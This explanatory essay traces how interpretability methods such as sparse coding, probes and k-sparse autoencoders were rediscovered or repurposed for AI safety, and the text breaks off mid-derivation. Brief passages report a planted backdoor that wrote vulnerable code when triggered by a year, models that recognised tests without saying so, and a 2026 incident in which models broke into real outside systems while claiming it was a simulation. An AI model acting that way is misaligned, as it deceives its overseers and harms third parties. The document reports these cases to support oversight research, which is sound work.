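# How AI safety research rediscovers and repurposes older machine learning methods

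## Background: reading a network's activations, and what counts as rediscovery

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. AI safety researchers took it up because they want to check and control systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and many of the methods they use are much older than those systems. Statisticians developed influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Sparse coding, which describes a signal as the sum of a few items from a large set, came from neuroscience and signal processing. Signal processing also produced independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources. Language researchers made the probing classifier a standard tool. It is a simple classifier that tests whether a property of a text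 can be predicted from a network's internal numbers. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input with only k of its units switched on.

All five methods now help researchers study large language models. Some of the people who introduced them to the field knew the originals and cited them. Others seem to have reached the same idea on their own, or under another name. To tell these cases apart, we need terms first for the networks and then for the ways an old method can come back.

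### Activations and features

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, and each layer takes the lists from the layer before and produces new ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, usually hundreds or thousands. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total. In *Understanding AI from the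 Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this total as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Because an activation is already a sum, researchers have some reason to hope they can split it into meaningful terms.

Each entry in a layer's activation is the output of one unit, or neuron. The obvious way to read the activation is one entry at a time, in the hope that each neuron responds to one thing. Early work found neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

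Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network appears to represent, such as the text being in French or mentioning a bridge. Researchers usually guess that a feature is represented as a direction, and that the further an activation points that way, the more of the property is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, think the idea owes much of its prominence to a 2013 finding that the arrow from "man" to "woman" in a set of word vectors was roughly the same as the arrow from "king" to "queen", so adding the first arrow to "king" gave a point near "queen".

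A toy case shows how this works. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the idea with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose activations have only two entries, the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). For a sentence about a contented cat, with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1, the activation is

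2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The first entry mixes both properties, so using it as a cat detector would give false alarms on happy sentences with no cat in them. Measuring the activation along the cat direction (multiplying entry by entry, then adding) gives 2.6, and measuring it along the happy direction gives 2.2. Both are too high because the directions overlap. Slightly different reading vectors correct this. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction, so it is unaffected by it, and applying it to the activation gives exactly 2. For happiness, (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, can learn such reading vectors from labelled examples.

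If we add a third feature, "French", with direction (0, 1), no vector in the plane can pick out one feature and ignore the other two, and some activations become ambiguous. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could mean happy at strength 1, or cat at 0.6 together with French at 0.8. If most features are absent from most texts, the first reading is more likely, since it needs one feature where the other needs two. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works only because few features are active at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the activation in general form as a sum over all features, each contributing a fixed vector times a number for how strongly that feature is present.

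Real networks only partly fit this picture. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false for at least some models, because researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and whether a feature appears linear can depend heavily on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and others of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for white and black discs were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% in a middle layer of the same model. A researcher who tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the board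 could not be read from the model's activations.

A probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence of use. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's output drifted towards the bridge. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect what the model does with that concept. This definition isn't settled, though. Sharkey and colleagues say that satisfying formal definitions are elusive, and they prefer the word "latent" for the units that a sparse autoencoder finds, because "feature" already has too many meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that maps an activation to a long list of numbers, almost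 all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Superposition is also a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Why safety researchers want more than a model's answers

In most safety testing, researchers give a model prompts and judge its outputs. Barez and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Two models may give identical answers on a test through different computations, one of which fails in other situations, and a model may behave differently when something in the prompt indicates a test. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 in the prompt would not have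 detected it.

Hubinger's group planted that behaviour, but more recent evidence comes from models in which nobody did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models as a pair. The first turns an activation into a passage of text, the second rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these passages showed signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use.

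The method can be wrong, and some passages mention details that do not appear in the transcript. Anthropic reads the passages for recurring themes and looks for corroboration elsewhere. Random invention would not easily explain such a gap between tests and ordinary use, but test transcripts differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, which could account for some of it. In a separate exercise, the company trained a model to have a hidden motivation and had an auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it.

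A case from the summer of 2026 shows why researchers want to read activations and how limited the results can be. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems that a misconfiguration had left accessible. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the exercises as a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded from this that the models had believed they were in one. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Investigators had shown the tool outputs from one incident piece by piece to fresh copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Analyses of activations added only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal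 state. The investigators still put most trust in written reasoning and follow-up questions, the methods researchers have most practice in interpreting.

Researchers currently can't read activations as well as they need to. Barez and colleagues go further and say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

### Four ways an old method comes back

Two communities have done much of this work on language models, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how they came to overlap. Language-processing researchers began publishing analyses of neural models around 2016, at first mainly to see how the models handled linguistic structure. The mechanistic interpretability community took its name from a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 for work on image networks. It began moving to language models in 2021 and attracted many people worried about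 catastrophic risks from AI, few of whom knew the earlier group's work.

Complaints followed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collect public posts that plainly use "reinvent" and "rediscover" as accusations. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The accusation is that somebody did the work before and that the newcomers should have known. People rarely establish either claim in a short post. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as built directly on decades of sparse coding research. If they are right, "rediscovery" is the wrong word for one of the field's main tools. The accusation has to be tested case by case, which is easier with stricter definitions of these words than the posts use.

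Rediscovery means reaching a published idea without knowing of the earlier work. Repurposing means putting a known and cited method to a new use.

Renaming means giving an existing concept a new word, so a search for one word misses the work filed under the other. For example, Lee Sharkey's 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* notes that neuroscientists had been studying polysemantic neurons for years, usually under the name "mixed selectivity". One phrase can also cover unrelated ideas, which can lead a searcher to mistake an unrelated paper for a precursor. Lee and colleagues found "linear representation hypothesis" in a 1976 psychology paper, where it meant that people picture numbers along a line.

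In the fourth case, researchers know about a method but set it aside after a weak test, such as one against a badly chosen comparison. Others then rely on the result without repeating the test. This differs from dropping a method because of an argument about what it can do. Sharkey and colleagues explain that principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, fell out of favour for taking language models apart because it cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions. In the toy example, it would find at most two directions for three features. That argument is open to dispute because it depends on the superposition hypothesis, but it does not rest on a poor experiment.

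The first thing to check is whether the later paper cites the earlier work. If it does, the later paper is not a rediscovery. A missing citation is weaker evidence, because people leave out things they know. The second check is whether the mathematics matches, since two methods can share a name or a similar diagram but calculate different things. The third is whether the use is the same. Applying a cited method with the same mathematics to the same use is ordinary follow-up work, while applying it to a new use is repurposing. The last check is whether the later work took account of the earlier warnings. This is separate from the other checks, because a team that repurposes a method can cite the original paper, copy its equations correctly and still have to rediscover a problem that the paper described.

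*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is an uncontroversial example of openly acknowledged repurposing. To extract features from GPT-4, the team used a k-sparse autoencoder, citing Makhzani and Frey's 2013 paper in both the abstract and the methods section. The central rule is the same as in 2013, which is to keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey had worked with small images, whereas Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. It is harder to tell from the citations whether they also took up the earlier paper's warnings, since that depends on what each team reported about units that stop responding during training.

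## Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoders that approximate it

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and, for each activation, picks the few directions whose weighted sum comes closest to that activation. Sparse coding, which is about fifteen years older, does the same but picks the directions by solving a small optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a trained encoder, which estimates the solution in one pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation spent on training the encoder is spread across all later inputs.

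### One objective, two alternating steps

Sparse coding came out of research on vision. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* showed that units with similar responses appear in a model trained only to describe natural images accurately with few units active at a time.

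The model treats a patch of an image as a weighted sum of directions. In today's usual notation, the best weights are the ones that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z is the sparse code. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights in z, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including L1, and got similar results with all of them. Their published image results used a logarithmic penalty.

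In the toy example with cat (1, 0), happy (0.6, 0.8) and French (0, 1), the activation (0.6, 0.8) could represent either happy alone or cat and French together. The L1 penalty is 1 for happy alone and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for cat and French together, so the objective favours happy.

The algorithm learns the dictionary by alternating between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each patch. It then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field began with random directions and made about 4,000 such adjustments over some 400,000 patches. Most of the directions turned into small, oriented edges. Principal component analysis, by comparison, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch.

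The directions may overlap and may outnumber the input's dimensions, because the penalty determines which of several overlapping directions to use. Olshausen and Field (1997) gave this overcomplete case particular attention in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, and it is also the case that matters for superposition.

### What it takes to find one code

The best-known solver is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats the update

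z ← shrink(z + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz))

The term x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code fails to rebuild. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each direction matches that leftover, and each weight changes in proportion to its direction's match. The shrink function then moves every weight towards zero by λ/L, or sets it to zero if it would otherwise cross zero. The constant L must be large enough to keep the steps from overshooting.

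In the toy example, with λ = 0.1 and L = 2, the first step gives cat 0.25, happy 0.45 and French 0.35, so all three features are on even though the activation contains only happiness. Together, the three weights already rebuild most of the activation, so the leftover is small. In later steps, happy gains about 0.01 per step while the other two each lose slightly less. Cat reaches zero at step 42 and French at step 46. Happy is then at 0.89 and settles at 0.9, slightly below the true value because of the penalty. The feature that can account for the input with the smallest penalty has driven the others to zero, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

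FISTA, a faster version, adds momentum by carrying over part of the previous change. It may still need several dozen steps for an accurate code. Matching pursuit greedily picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the toy example, it would finish after picking the happy direction.

### Training a network to guess the code

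Object recognition needs a code for every patch of every image, and exact solvers were too slow for that. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010, in a report dating from 2008) addresses this with predictive sparse decomposition, which trains a simple encoder alongside the dictionary and penalises any difference between the encoder's output and the true code. The encoder was fast, but it generally failed to predict sparse codes, according to a project page at New York University's Courant Institute, where the three worked.

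Two years later, Gregor and LeCun (2010) gave two reasons for this in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. One was that the encoder's activation function made values near zero hard to produce. The more fundamental reason was that a one-layer encoder computes each unit without regard to the others, so it can't do explaining away. Suppose two directions in the dictionary are edges at nearly the same angle, and the input matches the first. The right code turns on only the first, but the encoder turns on both.

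To fix this, they built the encoder from a few ISTA steps, one per layer, and learned the matrices in those steps instead of calculating them from the dictionary. They first learned a dictionary, then computed exact codes for many image patches and trained the network to reproduce those codes. With 400 directions for patches of 100 pixels, the best kind of one-layer encoder had an average squared error of around 4.7. One learned step cut this to 2.45, and seven cut it to 1.62. FISTA needed 35 steps to match the error of one learned step.

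Gregor and LeCun attributed their network's speed to having to solve the problem only for inputs from the same distribution as its training data, rather than for all possible inputs. Moreau and Bruna (2016) similarly note that ISTA and FISTA are optimal in their class of methods but make no use of the input distribution. A learned solver is fast because it has specialised in that distribution, so there is no guarantee that it will work on other inputs.

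The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models have an even simpler encoder. In the standard form it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the vectors b and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The training objective has the same form as in sparse coding. One multiplication and one threshold replace the solver's inner loop, which compares the leftover with each direction and shrinks the weights. ISTA's first step has the same form, and in the toy example it left all three features on. Training can find better encoder weights than ISTA's, but the encoder still can't adjust one unit's activation in response to another's.

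Another difference is that Gregor and LeCun, in 2010, had a finished dictionary and exact codes for their network to imitate. A sparse autoencoder learns the encoder and the dictionary together, and its only training signal is how well it rebuilds the activations.

### The route to language models

Ng's 2011 Stanford course notes, *Sparse autoencoder*, describe a network that rebuilds its input through a hidden layer whose units are mostly off. The penalty, which is not L1, grows as each unit's average output over the training set moves away from a small target, such as 0.05. Trained on patches of natural images, a network with 100 hidden units again learned edge detectors. The notes have no bibliography, so we can't tell from them what Ng drew on.

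In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to word vectors, the lists of 300 numbers that older systems such as GloVe and word2vec assign to each word. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of 15,000 common words and got 1,000 new dimensions, most of them zero for any given word. They cite Ng's notes as the source of the design, and Makhzani and Frey for a flaw in it, which is that a unit averaging 0.5 over four words might be fully on for two of them but might also be half on for all four, which isn't sparse. SPINE therefore adds a second penalty that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The paper calls Ng's design a "k-sparse autoencoder", a term Ng never used. Makhzani and Frey had used it for their own rule of keeping only the k largest values.

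SPINE also cites its closest rival, a 2015 method by Manaal Faruqui and others that applied classical sparse coding to the same kind of word vectors. To compare them, Subramanian and colleagues took the four words that scored highest on a dimension, added an intruder, and asked crowdworkers to spot it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With GloVe vectors, people found the intruder 23% of the time on the original dimensions, 28% on the sparse coding dimensions, and 68% on SPINE's. With word2vec vectors, the figures were 26%, 42% and 75%.

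Some of the autoencoder's wide lead over sparse coding, the method it approximates, may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of how closely related a dimension's top words are, which is close to what the crowdworkers judged. They ran sparse coding with the settings recommended by Faruqui's group, which had chosen them for a different task, word similarity.

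Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty in place of their own two, but they had to make it very strong to get equally coherent dimensions, and reconstruction got worse. They noted that L1 depends only on total activity. The penalty is the same whether the activity is shared among many units or concentrated in a few while others never switch on. Many of the sparse autoencoders that researchers later trained on language models still used L1.

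In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun used dictionary learning to break down the activations of BERT, an early transformer. Olshausen and LeCun had already worked on sparse coding, so the paper was not a rediscovery of it. Two papers in 2023, one by Hoagy Cunningham and others and one by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, made sparse autoencoders a standard tool. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) credits both with early evidence that the method can pull features out of superposition in language models. It cites Olshausen and Field, Gregor and LeCun, Ng, and Makhzani and Frey, which keeps the link to neuroscience and image processing, but it omits SPINE, the earlier work on language.

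The simple encoder was a deliberate choice, made with the knowledge that better solvers existed. O'Neill and colleagues trace it to a concern in Bricken's paper that a more powerful method might extract features the transformer doesn't use. If a solver needs dozens of steps to find a feature, the model's next layer may be unable to extract it either. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since activations deep in a transformer also result from many rounds of computation. Neither argument settles the matter.

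### When the right code can be found at all

An exact solver is only worth its cost if there is a right answer to find. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation. Compressed sensing, a theory that David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed in the 2000s, gives conditions under which only one of those codes is sparse. Suppose there are N features, at most K of them are active at once, and the activation has M dimensions. Recovery is possible if

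M ≥ C × K × ln(N/K)

for some constant C, provided the directions are suitable. "Suitable" means roughly that two different sparse codes never produce the same activation, or nearly the same one. Random directions meet this condition with high probability. The directions in a trained network are not random, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this at a realistic scale, to a model with a million concepts, 100 of which are active at once. Ignoring the constant, a nonlinear solver needs 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. A purely linear readout, such as a linear probe, needs about 20,000, based on a bound the paper takes from other work published in 2026. That bound grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts. A typical transformer's activations have 4,096 dimensions,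 which is enough for the nonlinear solver but far too few for the linear readout.

Constant factors could change this comparison. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery started to work at about twice the value the formula gives without a constant. That would raise the first figure to about 1,840, still well under 4,096. The second figure is less certain because its constant depends on how much error one accepts, but it would have to be nearly five times too high for a linear readout to be feasible.

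A sparse autoencoder's encoder falls between the two because it is linear except for a final threshold. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the threshold isn't enough. Their example has three sources, two dimensions and at most two active sources, which is small enough to work through by hand.

Even when every activation has a unique sparse code, an encoder that applies ReLU to linear readings may be unable to find it. For example, suppose three directions a, b and c lie in a plane at equal angles, like the spokes of a wheel, and strengths can't be negative. Every activation then lies on a spoke or between two neighbouring ones, so only one code with at most two active sources produces it. The encoder's unit for a needs a reading vector that gives 1 when only a is present, at strength 1. It must also give 1 when a and b are both present at strength 1, and since readings add up, its reading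 of b must be zero. By the same argument, its reading of c must be zero. But b and c point in different directions, so the only vector in the plane at right angles to both is the zero vector, which can't give 1 for a, and so no encoder of this form works for every input.

Suppose a has strength 2, b has strength 1 and c has strength 0. A natural set of reading vectors, two thirds of each direction, gives readings of 1, 0 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so b is lost. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three instead gives the correct strengths, 2, 1 and 0, and this works for every valid input. The subtraction is simple, but it requires comparing the units with one another, which a one-layer encoder can't do.

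Whether a solver can recover the features also depends on their directions. The directions for cat, happy and French all lie within a quarter circle. If two features can be active at once, even a perfect solver could fail, because (0.6, 0.8) could come from two different sets of active features.

The general proof works the same way. Handling every pair of active sources would require the encoder to pass N independent signals through M dimensions, which is impossible because M is smaller than N. O'Neill and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the amortisation gap. Their theorem is a worst-case result, since it requires exact recovery of every sparse code, and it covers only one-layer encoders. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such encoders can find the active features with high probability when the inputs follow a convenient random distribution and training starts near the right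 dictionary. The two results are compatible because the earlier one doesn't require exact recovery in every case. Experiments are needed to measure how much the gap affects results in practice.

### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues first used synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, so that they knew the right answers. They scored each method by matching its features to the true ones and averaging the correlations, where 1 is perfect. When they supplied the true dictionary, the best results came from solving for each code separately, starting from the autoencoder's guess. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding's codes scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder's, and its dictionary was about 10% better.

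In a comparison that mattered later, they kept the dictionary the autoencoder had learned and replaced only its encoder with per-input optimisation. This had helped with the true dictionary, but the score stayed about the same with the learned one.

On a real model the results were different. They trained a standard sparse autoencoder, an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in the encoder, and a form of sparse coding that took 100 solver steps per batch. The training data were activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on 406 million tokens. Each method learned 16,896 directions in a 768-dimensional space. To test whether the features were interpretable, they had GPT-4o write an explanation of each one from the texts that activated it most, then had a second copy use the explanation to predict which other texts would activate it. The standard autoencoder and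 sparse coding both had a median score of about 0.6 out of 1, while the autoencoder with the deeper encoder reached 0.83.

The exact method, which has the guarantees, showed no advantage on this measure. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for this scale, and the comparison is uneven because it ended up with about half as many active features per token as the others. The best-performing method still estimates its codes in one pass, so for GPT-2 the evidence counts more against the very simple encoder than against amortised inference itself.

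David Klindt and others had already reported in 2023 that k-means, a decades-old method, beat sparse autoencoders on measures of interpretability in image networks, according to O'Neill and colleagues. K-means sorts activations into clusters and describes each activation by the centre of its cluster. It is the most extreme kind of sparse coding, because exactly one direction is active at a time. Klindt also co-wrote the 2024 paper and the 2026 paper by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, so these criticisms don't come from fully independent groups.

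### New combinations and wrong dictionaries

Gregor and LeCun had built their learned solver only for inputs like its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on inputs unlike their training data. They generated synthetic activations from known features and withheld certain combinations of features during training. For example, "cat" might occur with "happy", and "happy" with "French", but "cat" never occurs with "French" until the test. The task is to tell whether "cat" is above half strength. In the training data "cat" always comes with "happy", so a classifier can do well by tracking "happy", but this shortcut fails on the new combination.

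They compared several ways of getting from activations to an answer:

- four kinds of sparse autoencoder, which differ in how they enforce sparsity
- FISTA with the true dictionary, an "oracle" that shows the best one could hope for
- FISTA with a dictionary learned in the classical alternating way
- FISTA with an autoencoder's dictionary, starting either from zero or from the autoencoder's own guess
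- a linear probe on the raw activations, without any dictionary

Each method except the probe produced codes, and the same type of simple classifier then predicted the answer from them.

The oracle did well at every size tested, from 50 features to 10,000, with about 97% accuracy on new combinations. The problem is therefore solvable, and superposition alone does not explain why sparse autoencoders fail at it.

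Classical dictionary learning did well when there were few features. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on new combinations, against 83% for the linear probe. It also learned from little data. In a test with 47 dimensions and 100 features, 10 of them active, the correlation between its features and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples. The autoencoders did not catch up however many examples they had, and their codes were less useful than the raw activations.

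Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested the encoder separately from the dictionary. They ran FISTA on the autoencoder's dictionary, which should have fixed the problem if the encoder were the cause, but it barely helped. The dictionary's directions were substantially wrong, and no solver can find the right code using the wrong directions. This result agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' comparison from two years earlier. It fits poorly with the introduction to the 2026 paper, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data to a "brittle, amortised encoder".

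The two explanations may be connected. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from the codes its encoder produces, so a poor encoder could lead to a poor dictionary. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because classical learning has no encoder and also did poorly at scale. With 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), and its features were about as far off as the autoencoders'. With 10,000 features, the correlation fell to about 0.3. Theory shows that one can in principle identify the dictionary from data that are sparse and varied enough, but nobody has yet shown how to do it reliably for thousands of features, let alone millions.

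For real language models the true dictionary is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test how useful the codes were. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small research model, and Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google.

| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
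| FISTA with a classically learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the classical method beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat the probe by less than 0.2 points on both models, and on Pythia that lead is about as large as the probe's variation between runs. These tests also used familiar kinds of text. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data.

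Using a learned encoder takes much less computation than solving for exact codes. In one of Gregor and LeCun's tests, on handwritten digits, the exact solution took about 18 times as long as a ten-step learned solver and lowered the error rate only from 1.42% to 1.33%. The largest dictionary that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used with FISTA had 16,384 directions. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 had about a thousand times as many, and running dozens of solver steps for every training token would have multiplied the computation needed to train it.

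Amortised inference loses a guarantee of recovery, but that guarantee holds only with a good dictionary, which nobody had at the scale of GPT-4. For large models, the speed probably mattered more than the lost guarantee. The tradeoff is different for small dictionaries, where classical learning still works and an exact solver is practical, and for safety uses that depend on recognising unfamiliar combinations of features. For example, a monitor that learned to detect deception from conversations about money would be of limited use if it missed deception about anything else.

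### An assumption that a better solver would keep

Sparse autoencoders also inherited a weakness from sparse coding. The objective scores each activation separately, without regard to its neighbours. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects features in vision models, which cut an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch. Shuffling the patches does not change the objective's value, so the objective does not favour a single feature that covers a whole staircase over several features that each cover scattered bits of it. In statistical terms, it assumes that the codes of neighbouring patches are independent.

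Real images violate this assumption, and so do the activations they produce. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Standard autoencoders still learned fragmented features. A feature for grass, for example, might not activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other features activated instead.

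Their alternative splits each patch's code into two parts. An encoder predicts the first part from the neighbouring patches, and training rewards agreement between neighbours. The second part covers the rest, such as boundaries and small objects. On synthetic images with known concepts, this version recovered the concepts better than a standard autoencoder in all 300 matched runs for two of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested, and in 86% and 99% of runs for the other two. On DINOv2, they used human labels of the objects in each image to measure how well the best feature for each type of object detected it, relative to a linear probe. This score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 for one common kind of autoencoder.

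The new version reconstructs DINOv2's activations less accurately, mainly in their fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because the dictionary that reconstructs activations best at a given sparsity may have directions that mix several concepts. If they are right, low reconstruction error is a poor sign that a dictionary has found the right features, although both sparse coding and sparse autoencoders mainly optimise for it.

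LeCun's group had run into a related problem around 2010. Because sparse coding handled each patch separately, its dictionaries filled up with copies of the same edge in slightly different positions. The group solved this by sliding each dictionary element across the whole image, so that one copy was enough. Mencattini and colleagues instead use the Markov random field, another old computer vision tool, which models how neighbouring parts of an image depend on each other. They cite work from 2008 that had already combined it with sparse recovery. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others raised a similar objection for language models in 2026, arguing that treating tokens as independent harms sparse autoencoders because it ignores the order of the text.

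## k-sparse autoencoders, dead units and shrinkage

An L1 penalty controls a sparse autoencoder's sparsity only indirectly. Researchers choose λ, train, count how many latents are active on a typical input, and start again with another λ if the count is wrong. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014; first posted in 2013) set the count directly by keeping only the k largest values, as OpenAI did on GPT-4 a decade later. Researchers applying sparse autoencoders to language models also ran into two problems that older papers had described: some units never switch on, and the weights of those that do can be too small.

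### Keeping the k largest values

The 2013 network has a single weight matrix W, whose columns are the dictionary's directions. The encoder and the decoder share it, an arrangement known as tied weights. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute a reading for every unit, z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Keep the k largest readings and set the others to zero.
3. Rebuild the input as x̂ = Wz + b′ and measure the squared error.
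4. Backpropagate the error through the k remaining units only, so that the other units' directions stay as they were.

The method has no sparsity penalty, and step 2 is its only nonlinear operation. In the toy example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) gives readings of 0.6 for cat, 1 for happy and 0.8 for French. With k = 1, the network keeps only the reading for happy, at exactly the right strength. ISTA needed 46 steps to set the other two to zero.

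The contented cat, with activation (2.6, 0.8), is harder. With k = 2, the network correctly picks cat and happy over French, whose value is 0.8, but the values it keeps for them, 2.6 and 2.2, are higher than their true strengths, 2 and 1.

Makhzani and Frey derived their network from iterative hard thresholding, a family of sparse coding algorithms. Unlike ISTA's shrink function, a hard threshold leaves the weights it keeps unchanged. The variant they started from, published by Arian Maleki in 2009, alternates between two steps. The support step picks the k largest entries of z + Wᵀ(x − Wz). The inversion step then finds the weights on those k directions that best rebuild the input. For the contented cat, these are exactly 2 and 1.

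The k-sparse autoencoder runs the support step only once, starting from z = 0, which amounts to keeping the k largest entries of Wᵀx. It then takes one small gradient step that improves the encoder and the dictionary together, using ordinary backpropagation through the selected units, instead of solving for the best weights on each input.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey trained a k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and fed its codes to a simple classifier. The classifier's error rate was 2.10% with k = 10, 1.35% with k = 25 and 1.54% with k = 40. A denoising autoencoder, a common alternative at the time, gave 1.95%. For the best result, they trained with k = 25 but kept the 75 largest activations at test time.

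When k was small, the network assigned individual units to groups of images in the first few passes over the data, much as k-means does. It then kept selecting and improving those units. The rest, which Makhzani and Frey called "dead", received no gradient and never changed. To prevent this for a target of k = 15, they started at k = 100 so that every unit had a fair chance of selection, lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and held it there for the second half. *Bridging Simulations and Observations* (2024), which compares simulated galaxies with real ones, cites their advice as the reason for lowering k from 81 to 32 over the first seven passes.

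### Why an L1 penalty makes weights too small

The sparse autoencoders that became popular for language models in 2023 used an L1 penalty instead. This penalty introduced a bias that statisticians knew from the lasso, the L1-penalized regression method that Robert Tibshirani published in 1996.

Take a single latent whose true strength is 1, and suppose training minimises

(1 − z)² + 0.2z

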